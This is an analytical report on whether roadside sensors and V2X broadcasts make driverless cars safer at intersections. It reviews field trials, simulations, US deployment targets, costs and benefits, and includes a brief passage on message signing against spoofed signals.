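A car eventually has to delete old information about other vehicles. In the *ITS Fairy* simulations, the car's software checked every half-second for entries more than one second old, so an entry could remain for up to 1.5 seconds. A car doing 40 mph travels 27 metres in that time. Deleting the entry removes a misleading position, but the vehicle may still be nearby.

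### "No one detected" and "no one there"

An object list with no cyclist on it may mean that there is no cyclist, or that a bus was blocking the roadside camera, the cyclist was out of range, or the software failed to recognise a person in dark clothes. The message has to specify which stretch of road the sensors could observe at that moment, so that the car can treat the rest as unknown.

Roadside sensors need a longer range when drivers speed. The cameras in the merging trial first detected vehicles at an average of 110 metres. That is more than the 77 metres in the 40 mph example, but a driver doing 60 mph would cover 115 metres in the same time.

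An "empty" message can be wrong even when the sensor has a clear view. Suppose a cyclist is in the blind zone on 5% of turns, and the detector finds 95% of cyclists and never raises a false alarm. In 10,000 turns, it misses 25 of 500 cyclists and reports an empty zone 9,525 times, so about one "empty" message in 380 is wrong. That is much lower than the one-in-20 chance of a cyclist without the detector, but a fleet that makes thousands of turns a day would still encounter some of the missed cyclists. Repeating the message ten times a second may not help much, because whatever hid the cyclist in one image will probably do so in the next. The car should still watch the edge of the blocked area and be ready to brake.

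Receiving no message gives the car even less assurance. In the scheme Grembek and colleagues propose, silence may mean that somebody is in the blind zone, that a message was lost or that there is no working equipment, so the car should drive as it would without roadside help. For traffic lights, the SAE draft would remove some of the ambiguity by requiring the roadside unit to keep transmitting when it has no valid signal data and flag the problem, but a unit without power can't do this.

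A car that misses an "empty" message is only delayed, but a car that misses a warning about a red-light runner will keep going through its green light, no safer than a car without a radio. If a company let its cars approach green lights faster because it expected such warnings, the cars would be less safe whenever the system failed.

Position broadcasts have the same weakness on a larger scale, because most road users don't send them. Receiving no broadcasts is almost no evidence that there are no pedestrians, bicycles or older cars nearby. Grembek and colleagues suggest that a smartphone app could report pedestrians and cyclists to the intersection. But people would have to install it, and a phone's estimate of its position is often wrong by several metres, so the system could confuse somebody waiting on the pavement with somebody stepping into the road.

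### Position errors and false messages

Errors of a metre or two can matter for cars as well. If a roadside camera's mount shifts by one degree, a vehicle 100 metres away appears about 1.7 metres to one side of its true position, roughly half a lane. The software may then place an approaching car in the turn lane when the car is going straight.

Errors in the MAP message can match a car to the wrong signal. The published standard requires the map's reference point to be within 20 centimetres of its true position, but every lane must also be drawn correctly from that point. The Utah Department of Transportation found that people who placed the lane points by hand were highly likely to make errors that violated the standard. Its team developed software that compares the points with a lidar scan of the road and suggests corrections. Roadworks can quickly make a map inaccurate, so the SAE draft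 lets staff mark it as invalid.

An attacker with a radio could broadcast a green light that doesn't exist or claim that an occupied blind zone is empty. To guard against this, each authorised sender signs its messages with a secret key and attaches a certificate from a trusted issuer. The receiver uses the certificate to check that the sender is authorised and that nobody has altered the message. Each message also carries a timestamp, which lets the receiver reject a genuine message that an attacker has recorded and replayed.

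A valid signature shows who sent a message but not whether its content is true. The inaccurate yellow times in Utah would have passed this check because they came from genuine equipment. The Utah project's partners therefore wrote a policy under which a certificate would also show that an intersection had passed its tests. They proposed monitoring intersections afterwards by comparing the broadcast signals with the movements of connected cars. If many cars appear to drive through a red at normal speed, the broadcast is probably wrong. Neither measure was in use when the department published its report.

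A car can also protect itself by requiring more evidence to speed up than to slow down. It can slow down in response to a single roadside message, since a false alarm usually delays it by only a few seconds. Before it goes faster than it otherwise would, it should require a recent, signed message that doesn't conflict with its sensors. This rule wouldn't stop an attacker from causing a traffic jam by reporting imaginary vehicles, so a fleet would also need a way to recognise and ignore a source that kept doing so.

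### Direct radio or the mobile network

Messages can reach a car directly from the roadside unit or through a mobile phone network. In the United States, direct messages use radio frequencies between 5.895 and 5.925 GHz. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* centers its plans on these frequencies but also includes some services on other networks. The published standard covers two direct technologies, an older one based on Wi-Fi and a newer one called C-V2X. The "C" stands for cellular, but C-V2X can send messages directly between radios without a phone mast. A receiver built for only one technology can't use the other.

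Direct radio avoids the trip through a distant computer and keeps working if the mobile network is overloaded. But it requires a roadside unit at every intersection and a special receiver in every car. A mobile network already covers most city streets, and driverless cars already connect to it, but its delays vary with coverage and with how many other people are using it. Yu and colleagues consider remote control through the cloud too slow and unpredictable for real-time decisions at an intersection, and use a short direct link instead.

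The choice between the mobile network and direct radio depends on how quickly the information goes out of date. The mobile network suits new maps, power-cut notices and predictions that a light will stay green for another 20 seconds, because these are still useful if they arrive several seconds late. Grembek and colleagues thought a smartphone app would be the easiest way to deliver their messages, including those about blind zones. This could work for permission to turn, because a car can discard a late message and keep waiting. The case for direct radio is much stronger for a warning about a red-light runner, which has only a second or two to arrive and can't be sent again in time.

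## Experiments with roadside help

Researchers have given automated cars roadside information at a few real junctions and many simulated ones, and most report large benefits. Whether a robotaxi would benefit as much depends on how the unaided car in the comparison drives, because it is easy to improve on a car that doesn't slow down when its view is blocked.

### A hidden junction in Ulm

*Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* (Müller, Strohbeck and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the earlier tests on a public road, at a yield junction in Ulm, Germany, where a house hides the traffic on the main road. Cameras and lidars at the junction tracked that traffic. A server predicted where each vehicle would go and sent these predictions to an automated test car over a mobile network, with a delay of 10 to 20 milliseconds.

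The sensors covered about 85 metres of the main road. A vehicle at the 30 km/h limit takes ten seconds to travel that far, which gave the self-driving car time to plan a merge before reaching the junction. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h would take only six seconds.

The car's planner evaluated about a hundred possible merges, such as going ahead of an approaching vehicle or behind it. It rejected those above a risk limit and chose the best of the rest based on comfort, speed and remaining risk. It also allowed for the chance that the roadside data was unreliable, and it always kept a fail-safe option.

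In real traffic, the car merged smoothly when the road was clear or the gap ahead of the next vehicle was large enough. When it had to merge behind another vehicle, it slowed early to match that vehicle, and when it found no gap, it stopped at the yield line. If an approaching driver unexpectedly turned off the main road, the car changed its plan and merged into the gap. The researchers checked lane keeping in 15 merges, and the car never left its lane, though it once came within 10 centimetres of the edge.

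Müller and colleagues did not repeat the merges without roadside data, so their test shows that a real car can use such data at a junction where the view is blocked, but not how much time or risk the data saved. An unaided car would probably have crept toward the yield line until it could see past the house.

### Crash tests with twelve roadside cameras

In *CarlaNCAP*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) compared cars with and without roadside help, using scenarios from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. Euro NCAP tests automatic emergency braking by putting a dummy pedestrian or cyclist in the car's path. The researchers rebuilt these scenarios in the CARLA simulator at an intersection with 12 roadside units, mounted about seven metres up on lamp posts and traffic lights.

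The researchers counted a crash as avoided if a camera detected the person in three consecutive images, a tenth of a second apart, while the car still had time to stop. They allowed 25 milliseconds for processing and communication, and assumed the car braked hard, at 7.72 m/s². They scored the car's own camera and each roadside unit separately. In a second set of tests, they also scored all the roadside units together.

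| Scenario | Car alone | Single roadside units | All roadside units together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from behind parked vehicles, first set | 66% | 0% to 100% | Not reported |
| Cyclist crossing from the right, first set | 33% | Up to 100% | Not reported |
| Cyclist crossing from the right, second set | About 31% | 0% to 31% | About 95% |
| Cyclist crossing the street the car turns into | 33% | 0% to 25% | About the same as the car |
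| Pedestrian crossing the street the car turns into | About 25% | Up to 75% | 100% |

The large differences between units came mostly from where their cameras pointed. In the first pedestrian scenario, two units prevented every crash, while four others prevented none because their cameras pointed down the incoming roads and never had the pedestrian in view for long enough.

Almost none of the camera layout suited the turning scenarios with a cyclist. The cameras faced the incoming roads and the middle of the intersection, and Gamerdinger and colleagues say the turning car's approach lay largely outside their main view. The tests scored detection of the cyclist, so the cameras presumably also had a poor view of the mouth of the side street, where the two paths met. Combining the units barely helped because they had the same blind spot. In the second set of tests with a cyclist crossing from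 the right, the units had different blind spots, so together they detected the cyclist early enough far more often than any one of them did alone.

The paper's headline result, an improvement from 33% to 100%, comes from the first set and supports the claim that two or three cameras can be enough. But in the second set, in a scenario with the same name, no single unit did better than 31%. The researchers attribute the lower scores to more complex scenarios but don't explain what changed in this one. For a city planning an installation, the 95% from combined units is a better guide than the 100% from a single well-placed camera.

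The unaided car was also weak. It relied on one forward camera, although the simulated car had a lidar, and it kept its speed until it detected somebody. According to the paper's description, the cyclist came into view 17 metres before the crossing point and, at 15 km/h, would reach it about four seconds later. A car at 60 km/h needs 18 metres to stop at the assumed braking rate, so it could start braking as late as 1.1 seconds or so before it would reach that point. If the simulated wall matched that description, better detection could have prevented many of these crashes without any roadside help.

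The roadside units helped little where nothing blocked the view. The car avoided every crash with a cyclist or pedestrian travelling ahead of it in the same lane. Darkness usually changed the results by less than three percentage points, partly because the simulated streets had lamps. The tests did not measure false alarms, which matter more when a report from any one of 12 cameras can make the car brake.

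### Choosing where the sensors go

Engineers can look for gaps like those before installing anything. In *Optimal Placement of Roadside Infrastructure Sensors towards Safer Autonomous Vehicle Deployments*, Vijay, Cherian and colleagues (2021) start with a three-dimensional model of a junction and a list of possible sensor locations. Their software sends virtual rays from each location and records which points on the road they reach. It then finds the smallest set of sensors that covers as many points as sensors at every location would.

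The test used a T-junction with 1,008 points spaced a metre apart and between 51 and 79 candidate sensor positions. When the candidate positions were closer together, the software could cover the junction with fewer sensors. Adding shipping containers and two articulated trucks sharply reduced the share of positions from which an average point was visible.

Height makes a large difference to how much road a vehicle hides. If a sensor is at height H and a vehicle of height h stands at distance D from it, the hidden stretch of ground behind the vehicle has length

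L = hD/(H − h)

For a sensor mounted seven metres up, a van two metres high and 20 metres away hides the eight metres of road behind it. A truck four metres high at the same distance hides 27 metres. From 2.4 metres up, the height Vijay and colleagues use when calculating their lidar's range, the van hides 100 metres and the sensor can't see over the truck. A second sensor on the opposite corner can cover most of the hidden road.

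Because the software chose the smallest possible number of sensors, it removed overlap between them, so a broken unit or a truck parked somewhere new could leave a gap in coverage. It also treated every point on the asphalt as equally important and ignored the pavement, where a pedestrian waits before stepping out. For the right turn that the Berkeley engineers analysed, it would make more sense to cover the car's blind zones, preferably from two directions, before covering places the car can already see.

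### Sending a car only what it is missing

The *ITS Fairy* service sends a car information only about hidden road users whose paths may soon come close to its own. Wang and colleagues tested it in an emulation that ran simulated traffic through much of the software a real service would use. Buildings blocked the view at a lane merge and at a four-way intersection where four cars arrived together. The cars used the same collision-avoidance software with and without the service.

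During each encounter, the car's software calculated the time left until the two vehicles would be closest to each other, and the main measure was the lowest value it calculated. At the four-way intersection, the median for unaided cars was 1.25 seconds at 30 km/h and no more than 0.03 seconds from 40 to 80 km/h. With the service, the median was 4.83 seconds at 30 km/h and fell gradually to 2.24 seconds at 80 km/h. The lowest value in any aided encounter at 80 km/h was two seconds.

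These margins measure how early the car's software identified the conflict, and the researchers say they are not a collision rate. The unaided software could calculate a time only once the other vehicle was in view and within 50 metres. A margin near zero could mean that the car crashed or that it braked just in time.

Frequent checks protect the service against lost messages, but the figures from the lane merge show how abruptly that protection fails. With 80% of the messages to the car deleted, the median margins were:

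| Checks for missing road users | 90 km/h | 100 km/h | 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a second | 5.49 s | 4.68 s | 3.61 s |
| Five a second | 5.44 s | 4.52 s | 3.51 s |
| One a second | 2.29 s | 0.04 s | 0.08 s |
| No service | 0.01 s | 0.04 s | 0.08 s |

At one check a second, some encounters kept most of their margin and others lost nearly all of it, depending on whether a message arrived in time, and the median does not show this split. Five checks a second also gave less protection than the medians alone would indicate, because a quarter of the encounters at 120 km/h had margins of 1.36 seconds or less.

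With one check a second, a car travels 33 metres between checks at 120 km/h and 14 metres at 50 km/h. Infrequent checks should therefore be less of a problem in city traffic, but the researchers did not test lost messages at the intersection or at city speeds.

The aided cars usually got through sooner. At the lane merge, they took about 11% less time at 30 km/h and 45% to 47% less at 120 km/h, because the unaided cars detected the conflict late and often braked to a stop. On one route through the four-way intersection, however, the aided cars were about a second slower at 80 km/h.

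The service depends on something having detected the hidden road user. In this emulation, vehicles reported their own presence and what they sensed, so the server had the information it needed. On a real street, it would receive information about a cyclist without a transmitter only if a connected vehicle or roadside sensor had the cyclist in view.

### Coordinated driving on a Tokyo campus

Yu and colleagues went further and let a roadside computer drive the cars through the intersection. In their trial at the Institute of Science Tokyo, published in August 2026, a small real car approached a campus intersection while a virtual car approached on another road. When each car came within 25 metres of the roadside unit, the unit's computer took over and sent it steering and speed commands. A pedestrian entered an area hidden from the real car.

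| Measure | Each car planned for itself | Roadside computer coordinated them |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the pedestrian when stopped | 3.2 m | 8.5 m |
| Time spent stopped | 6.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Time to pass through | 15.2 s | 12.1 s |

The trial tested whether a central computer handles the manoeuvre better than cars that plan for themselves when both have the roadside unit's detections. Both systems detected the hidden pedestrian and braked, so the improvement doesn't measure the value of detecting one.

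Even that comparison involved two different driving systems. The roadside computer used a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties, while the other cars used Autoware, an open-source driving system. The roadside policy might have stopped farther away simply because it had learned to brake earlier. An onboard planner with the same information, set to brake as early, might have done as well without the car handing control to the roadside computer.

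The prototype took about 180 milliseconds from sensing to the car's first physical response, and 100 of those came after the car received the command. A faster radio link would therefore have shortened the response time only a little.

Yu and colleagues also simulated three Japanese intersections, each with 20 vehicles, six of them connected. Over 2,000 passages, their system had a lower rate of conflicts than Autoware or the simulator's own driving software. In these simulations, the Autoware cars relied on their own view, so the difference reflects both extra information and coordination. Even together, the two experiments don't show how much the information alone helps.

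### From better detection to fewer collisions

Many studies of cooperative perception measure only how accurately a computer detects objects. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes such a test with recordings from an intersection in Garching, near Munich. With its own camera and lidar, a car scored 61% on a measure that penalises placing objects farther away than they are. Adding roadside cameras and lidar raised the score to 68%. With lidar alone, the improvement was less than one percentage point.

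The test was meant to measure how well the system detected objects relevant to the car's own view, so it left out objects that were completely hidden from the car, such as a cyclist entirely behind a van. The improvement came from detecting partly visible objects more accurately and making fewer false detections.

The paper then turns the higher score into an estimate of collisions. It begins with 10.95 collisions a year at a busy intersection and assumes that automated cars would halve them to 5.48. It estimates the further reduction from cooperative perception as

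0.8 × (√5.48 ÷ 5) × 7.5 ≈ 2.81

which leaves 2.67 collisions a year, or 51% fewer. Only the 7.5, the rise in the detection score, comes from the test. The 0.8 is an assumed correlation between scores and collisions, and the 5 is an assumed spread of scores. The square root is the random variation expected in a yearly count of collisions, which would exist even if every car detected objects equally well.

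The formula gives an impossible result for a very safe fleet. If automated cars had already removed 96% of the collisions, as in Waymo's intersection figures, about 0.44 a year would remain. The formula would then subtract 0.79, giving a negative number of collisions. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are strong and calls for long-term field studies, so its 51% figure is best read as an illustration.

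In *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), a different team from the designers of *ITS Fairy*, object to this kind of inference because a detection score treats a missed parked car and a missed car on a collision course as equal failures. They also criticise simulations that stage a few simple encounters in light traffic. They wanted to calculate risk from real traffic.

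They used drone recordings of signalised intersections in four Chinese cities, which show vehicles hidden from one another on the ground, and four types of road from Waymo's public data. For every pair of road users, they calculated when something blocked the view between them. During those periods, they gave the pair a risk from 0 to 1:

P = kΔv/d²

Here Δv is their relative speed, d is the distance between them, and k is larger when their predicted paths are about to overlap. Any result above 1 counts as 1.

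The researchers add up P over the time that the view is blocked to get the Risk of Tracking Loss, measured in milliseconds. For example, with k set to 3, a hidden vehicle 10 metres away with a relative speed of 15 m/s has a risk of 0.45. If that lasted 0.2 seconds, it would add 90 milliseconds. The researchers class anything above 200 milliseconds as high. Each road user's score is the value from its worst episode.

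They then let a growing share of the vehicles exchange what they detected. The table gives the average score of the worst-off tenth of road users, as a percentage of its value with no sharing, across 12 combinations of place and type of encounter.

| Share of vehicles connected | Risk remaining |
|---|---|
| 25% | 85% to 93% |
| 50% | 65% to 82% |
| 75% | 35% to 64% |
| 90% | 16% to 42% |
| 100% | 0% to 25% |

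Most of the benefit therefore came late, partly because the measure is an average over the worst-off tenth, which can stay high even when only a small minority of vehicles is unconnected. The table is useful for a government considering all traffic, but it doesn't show how much a single connected robotaxi would gain.

Connecting all the vehicles removed nearly all the risk except on a merging lane, where a quarter of it remained, and on an ordinary road, where 5% remained. Some vehicles in those two places were hidden from every other vehicle, so no one had information about them to share. A fixed roadside sensor might detect such vehicles, but the study did not include any.

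The researchers also tried letting connected vehicles broadcast to all the others. In one set of tests in Tianjin, the score fell from 124 milliseconds to 18 when a quarter of the vehicles did this, but only to 43 when three-quarters shared information among themselves. The other vehicles, which the researchers call "non-connected", would each need a receiver and a driver who acted on its warnings. A robotaxi fleet could supply the broadcasts, and much of the benefit would then go to human drivers.

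Wang and colleagues assumed that messages arrive instantly and never get lost. Their score measures danger more directly than a detection score does, but it doesn't count crashes. They chose the values of k, and the score gives a car no credit for slowing down when its view is blocked. They checked that scores were generally higher in heavier traffic and that high scores picked out plausible near misses, but not whether places with higher scores had more collisions.

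### Public deployments

The largest American field results come from human drivers. Starting in 2015, the U.S. Department of Transportation (USDOT) funded connected-vehicle pilots in New York City, Tampa and Wyoming. USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024) reports that warnings in New York reduced red-light running by 41%. In Wyoming, drivers warned of a collision ahead slowed within three seconds in 85% of cases.

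A warning about red lights would do little for a driverless car that already stops at them. It could help indirectly by stopping a human driver who would otherwise have hit that car. But the 41% is a change in behaviour among drivers of equipped city vehicles, and it can't be converted directly into a reduction in crashes.

Automotive Fleet's *Tampa Pilot Project Proves Safety Value of Connected Vehicle Technologies* (2022) reports that Tampa's project issued more than 22,000 warnings of all kinds and prevented 21 potential crashes with pedestrians. Counting a potential crash means judging what would have happened without the warning. Showing that the equipment reduced crashes would require comparing the crashes of similar drivers with and without it.

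The pilots also exposed problems that most simulations leave out. Tall buildings in New York disrupted satellite positioning, so suppliers had to add motion sensors, map matching and position estimates from roadside radios. In Tampa, an amateur radio operator's signal slowed data uploads by up to half. In Wyoming, trailers blocked trucks' radio signals until engineers moved the antennas to the side mirrors.

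A newer federal programme, the V2X Accelerator, has sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes demonstrations in Texas in July 2026 and Utah in August, with Arizona's planned for later in the year. The Texas and Utah demonstrations both included red-light warnings and protection for pedestrians and cyclists, and Texas also included warnings for right turns on red. The Texas equipment kept reporting the signals and detecting people in rain so heavy that drivers could barely make out the signals.

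That is good evidence that the messages can get through when cameras and people have trouble seeing. The demonstrations tested whether the equipment was ready and did not measure its effect on crashes. USDOT plans to evaluate the effects in the next phase, which lasts at least 12 months, so full results are unlikely before the second half of 2027. The vehicles include ordinary cars with built-in receivers. The Utah Department of Transportation describes an event in the state where a General Motors vehicle warned its human driver when it was approaching a red light too fast (UDOT, 2026).

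### The missing comparison

None of these experiments or pilots measured whether roadside information reduced real crashes for a capable driverless car. They differ in what the car could do without roadside help and in what the researchers counted.

| Experiment | The car without the added help | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, Ulm | No unaided runs | Timing of merges and lane keeping |
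| Gamerdinger and colleagues | One forward camera, with braking only after detection | Crashes that emergency braking could avoid |
| Wang and colleagues, *ITS Fairy* | Detected vehicles within 50 metres, then reacted | Time left before the closest approach |
| Yu and colleagues, campus trial | Had the roadside detections, but planned for itself | Stopping distance and delay |
| *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* | One forward camera and a lidar, on recorded data | Detection scores |
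| Wang and colleagues, occlusion risk | Could not react, because the traffic was recorded | A calculated risk score |

None of these cars had sensors comparable to those on Waymo's newest system, though better sensors would not reveal a cyclist behind a wall. The difference in planning matters more, because a good planner slows down for the wall itself, while the unaided cars in the two crash-avoidance simulations reacted only after detecting somebody. Those simulations therefore probably overstate how many crashes roadside help would prevent for a cautious robotaxi. Much of the benefit for such a car should be time saved, and the main exception is protection from red-light runners.

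Directly measuring whether roadside help reduces crashes would take an enormous amount of driving. Suppose it halved Waymo's rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, which is 0.055 per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, a study would need about 49 crashes without help and 25 with it, or roughly 900 million miles in each condition. Waymo's fleet drove four million miles a week in early 2026, and at that pace the two conditions together would take more than eight years.

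A smaller trial could still answer much of the question. The operator of any fleet that receives roadside data could switch the data on and off at random for the same cars at the same junctions, then compare waiting times, hard braking and how often a hidden road user appeared too close for the car to stop. The roadside sensors could keep recording in both conditions, so researchers would know about hidden road users even when the car received no roadside data.

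## Installation, cost and use by car developers

A trial like that would need robotaxis with receivers and many intersections that broadcast. The federal government has set targets for the intersections. It last surveyed road agencies about connected-vehicle equipment in 2023, before it adopted those targets, so the survey can't show how close the country is to meeting them.

### Targets and progress

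In August 2024, USDOT (2024) released the final version of its national V2X plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*. The plan's main targets for roads run to 2036:

| Target year | National Highway System with V2X | Signalised intersections in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | All the nation's intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 25% | No target |
| 2031 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 2036 | 100% | 85% | 75% |

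The National Highway System consists of the interstates and other major roads. The U.S. Department of Transportation also wanted two carmakers to commit to vehicles that can use the reserved radio frequencies by the 2028 model year. It called all these goals "aspirational" and attached no legal requirement or dedicated money to them.

Georgia is one of the more advanced states. METRO Magazine's *Georgia DOT Celebrates Connected Vehicle Technology Integration* reports that, before 2025, the state had connected-vehicle equipment at more than 1,200 signalised intersections and over 700 other sites ready for C-V2X, some on interstates. Its transportation department had also planned ten years of funding to equip every signal on state routes.

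Those 1,200 intersections are about a third of 1% of the national total, which *The Need for Speed* (Chace, 2026) puts at more than 350,000 signals. Chace, who heads ITS America, a trade body for transport technology, gave that figure in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. *Alignment with USDOT V2X Goals* (Brook, 2023), a set of slides from the company P3Mobility, gives an older, lower figure of "300,000+ intersections" as the base for the national targets. On that base, the 2031 target means equipping about 120,000 intersections, a hundred times as many as Georgia had.

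The Trump administration has continued the V2X work. The U.S. Department of Transportation's research office still describes widespread V2X as its focus in *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Retrospective Analysis and Looking Into the Future*, published in May 2026. According to the department, the $60 million programme in Arizona, Texas and Utah also continues, and the Arizona site, in Maricopa County, is to equip 750 signalised intersections and about 400 vehicles.

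New funding is modest. ITS JPO (2026), the same research office, offered up to $17 million for prototypes of intersection safety systems. That would equip at most 680 intersections at the Berkeley engineers' prices, discussed below. The department also announced $20 million for digital corridors, but FleetOwner's *DOT directs $20 million to launch Great American Digital Corridors program* (2026) describes a programme for sharing highway data, which would do little to help cars turn left in a city.

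Federal policy on driverless cars assumes that they will manage without V2X. The department released a national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September 2026. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) explains that the strategy makes no binding rules but explicitly does not make V2X a condition of deployment. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the department does not expect states or cities to invest in roads specifically for these vehicles in the foreseeable future. The two policies are compatible, because most of the drivers a connected intersection could help are human. But with no dedicated money and two years left, the 2028 targets seem unachievable unless many more states follow Georgia.

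### Why cities and carmakers waited for each other

Intersection broadcasts only help cars that have receivers, so cities and carmakers each gain little from installing equipment before the other does. Verizon's *V2X the opportunity is now* calls this a "chicken or egg" problem that is more than 20 years old.

Under President Obama, NHTSA proposed requiring new cars and light trucks to have radios that let them communicate with each other, but it dropped the idea during the first Trump administration, according to LAist's *U.S. presses the 'reset button' on technology that lets cars talk*. John Bozzella, who leads the main carmakers' association, told reporters in 2024 that "regulatory uncertainty" had hampered deployment.

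Much of that uncertainty concerned the radios. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had reserved 75 megahertz of spectrum for road safety, then cut this to 30 and chose C-V2X over the older DSRC radios. Cities that had installed DSRC early now owned equipment that was being phased out. In a presentation, the National Academies told state agencies to expect to move their DSRC radios to a single channel and eventually replace them. The trade blog SemiWiki reported that at least one supplier offered to buy the old units back. Georgia needed FCC waivers before it could install C-V2X radios. Cities that had waited avoided this problem, which gives anyone asked to go first now a reason to wait.

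Microwave Journal's *The challenges and opportunities with implementing V2X* notes that the number of vehicles built in North America with V2X (vehicle-to-everything communication) fell in 2020, when a single model, the Cadillac CTS, went out of production. It forecast that only 16% of the vehicles built there in 2030 would have V2X unless the law required it.

That share limits messages between vehicles more than messages from roadside units. If 16% of all vehicles on the road had radios, both vehicles in a random pair would have them only 2.6% of the time (0.16 × 0.16). A roadside unit with its own detectors needs a receiver in only one of the two, so it could help any given driver in 16% of encounters. This is a good reason to start with intersections, as road agencies and carmakers proposed in a joint plan that ITS America (2023) published. The 16% figure is for new vehicles, though,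 and drivers replace roughly one vehicle in 20 each year, so production at the 2030 rate would raise the share of all vehicles with radios by less than one percentage point a year.

A government can own both the signals and the vehicles, so public fleets can benefit from V2X without waiting for anyone else to buy a radio. Government Executive (2024) reported that emergency crews and school bus drivers were already using V2X to turn lights green. USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communications* reports that two school buses in Fulton County, Georgia, could communicate with 62 signalised intersections. USDOT found that giving the buses priority cut their stops by more than 40% and their travel time by more than 13%, though two buses are a very small test.

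China's government can also get both sides to start at once, by paying for roadside equipment while steering its carmakers. No American agency has the power or budget to do that. Chace told the senators that China was moving "aggressively" to build technology into its transport system as a national strategy, but gave no figures for what it has installed and had an interest in presenting it as a rival. Even if China has equipped many roads, that wouldn't show that the cars using them crash less.

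### What driverless developers use

In 2019, Grembek and colleagues wrote that the developers of driverless cars were all trying to make them work without help from road infrastructure. So few American traffic signals broadcast live data that Waymo's cars must have driven nearly all of their 271 million miles without it, whether or not they could have received it. They therefore don't need this data to operate at their present level of safety.

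After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo began notifying its cars of power cuts to keep them moving. This is the clearest case of the company sending its cars information about signals. Argo, before it closed, tested roadside messages as an additional sensor input. In September 2026, Lockridge's magazine, *Heavy Duty Trucking*, carried an announcement that the developer Kodiak would connect its driverless trucks to a system that lets enforcement agencies check inspection data and decide whether a truck may bypass a roadside screening site. All three are optional aids, though Kodiak's does not concern intersections.

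Developers have given several reasons for avoiding dependence, including liability and the difficulty of selling a car that works in only one country. Patchy coverage is perhaps the hardest problem to solve. Suppose a trip passes 20 signals in an area where 85% of signals broadcast, which is the plan's goal for large metropolitan areas by 2036. If the equipped signals were scattered at random, the chance that all 20 would broadcast is about 4% (0.85²⁰). The car would still need to cross the remaining intersections using only its own sensors and maps. A developer therefore can't save money by removing sensors or simplifying the planner, and any receiver is an extra cost.

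People who want V2X mostly have human drivers in mind. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, said it might have prevented a series of truck crashes on the Ohio Turnpike that killed four people, LAist reported. State road agencies welcomed the 2024 national V2X deployment plan because it let them move "beyond pilots and demonstrations to deployment at scale", their representative said in AASHTO Journal's *USDOT Unveils National V2X Deployment Plan*. Neither argument implies that driverless cars need V2X to be safe.

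Chace, whose organisation exists to promote this equipment, didn't claim that either. In the testimony, Chace asked Congress for national rules on driverless cars covering safety cases, crash reports and vehicle design, but not for a requirement that the cars be connected. "It is not a question of whether the technology will work", Chace said of automated vehicles.

Federal researchers are still interested in combining the two technologies. In 2026, USDOT offered up to $5 million for prototypes of cooperative driving automation in vehicles supplied by carmakers. The small sum and the focus on prototypes suggest that robotaxi services will not use it regularly any time soon.

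### The cost of equipping every signal

Grembek and colleagues estimated that upgrading an intersection would cost $25,000 to $50,000, depending on its size and existing sensors. At that rate, upgrading 300,000 signals would cost $7.5 billion to $15 billion, or $8.75 billion to $17.5 billion using Chace's figure of 350,000.

The engineers based the lower end of their estimate on an intersection described in a 2016 paper, and prices in general have risen by roughly 30% since they published the estimate. The Arizona project allows a rough check. If the three federal sites share the $60 million equally, Maricopa County has $20 million for 750 intersections, or about $27,000 each. That money must also pay for equipment in 400 vehicles and for testing, though the county may be adding its own funds. The Berkeley range therefore still seems plausible for installing radios, but it may be too low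 for an intersection that also needs enough cameras or lidars to cover every blind zone, since a single badly placed camera can leave a cyclist undetected.

The equipment also costs money to maintain. Chace points out that software and data services often carry annual fees and need continual security updates, while public agencies' purchasing rules suit one-time purchases, such as bridges. If the equipment lasts ten years and annual maintenance costs a tenth of its purchase price, each intersection would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year, and 300,000 intersections would cost $1.5 billion to $3 billion a year.

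### Who would get the benefit

Roadside units would be a bad purchase for a robotaxi company buying them alone. Waymo's fleet, driving four million miles a week, would have about 11 injury crashes a year with other vehicles at intersections across all its cities if its present crash rate holds. Equipping Maricopa County's 750 intersections at the Berkeley price would cost $19 million to $38 million, and most of those 11 crashes would happen outside the county. The purchase becomes more worthwhile as fleets grow, because the same roadside unit can serve any number of cars.

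Time savings make little difference to this. In one simulated left turn, allowing for hidden traffic delayed the car by 3.8 seconds. If each of 3,000 robotaxis made 50 such turns a day and roadside messages eliminated the delay, the fleet would save 158 hours a day. Chace quotes a federal estimate that the average car commuter lost 63 hours to traffic in 2024, costing nearly $1,500, or about $24 an hour. At that rate, the fleet's saving is worth around $1.4 million a year. People queuing behind the robotaxis would also save time, but the operator wouldn't be paid for it.

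Human drivers have far more crashes that the national programme could prevent. The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the programme would have to prevent about 115 to 230 deaths a year to cover its cost through lives saved alone. That is only 2.7% to 5.5% of the 4,204 deaths at signalised intersections in 2022.

Those drivers are hard to reach because, as Utah DOT (2026) explains, a device in the vehicle has to receive the broadcast and work out whether to warn the driver. Crashes that involved someone running a red light killed 1,272 people. If 16% of the drivers who ran the lights had receivers, and warnings prevented 41% of the deaths in their crashes (the reduction in red-light running in New York's trial), the programme would save about 83 lives a year. That is short of the target, and it will be many years before 16% of all vehicles have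 receivers. Fewer injuries and other kinds of warning would add to the benefit, but drunk drivers and those fleeing the police may be less likely to heed a warning than the city employees who drove New York's test vehicles.

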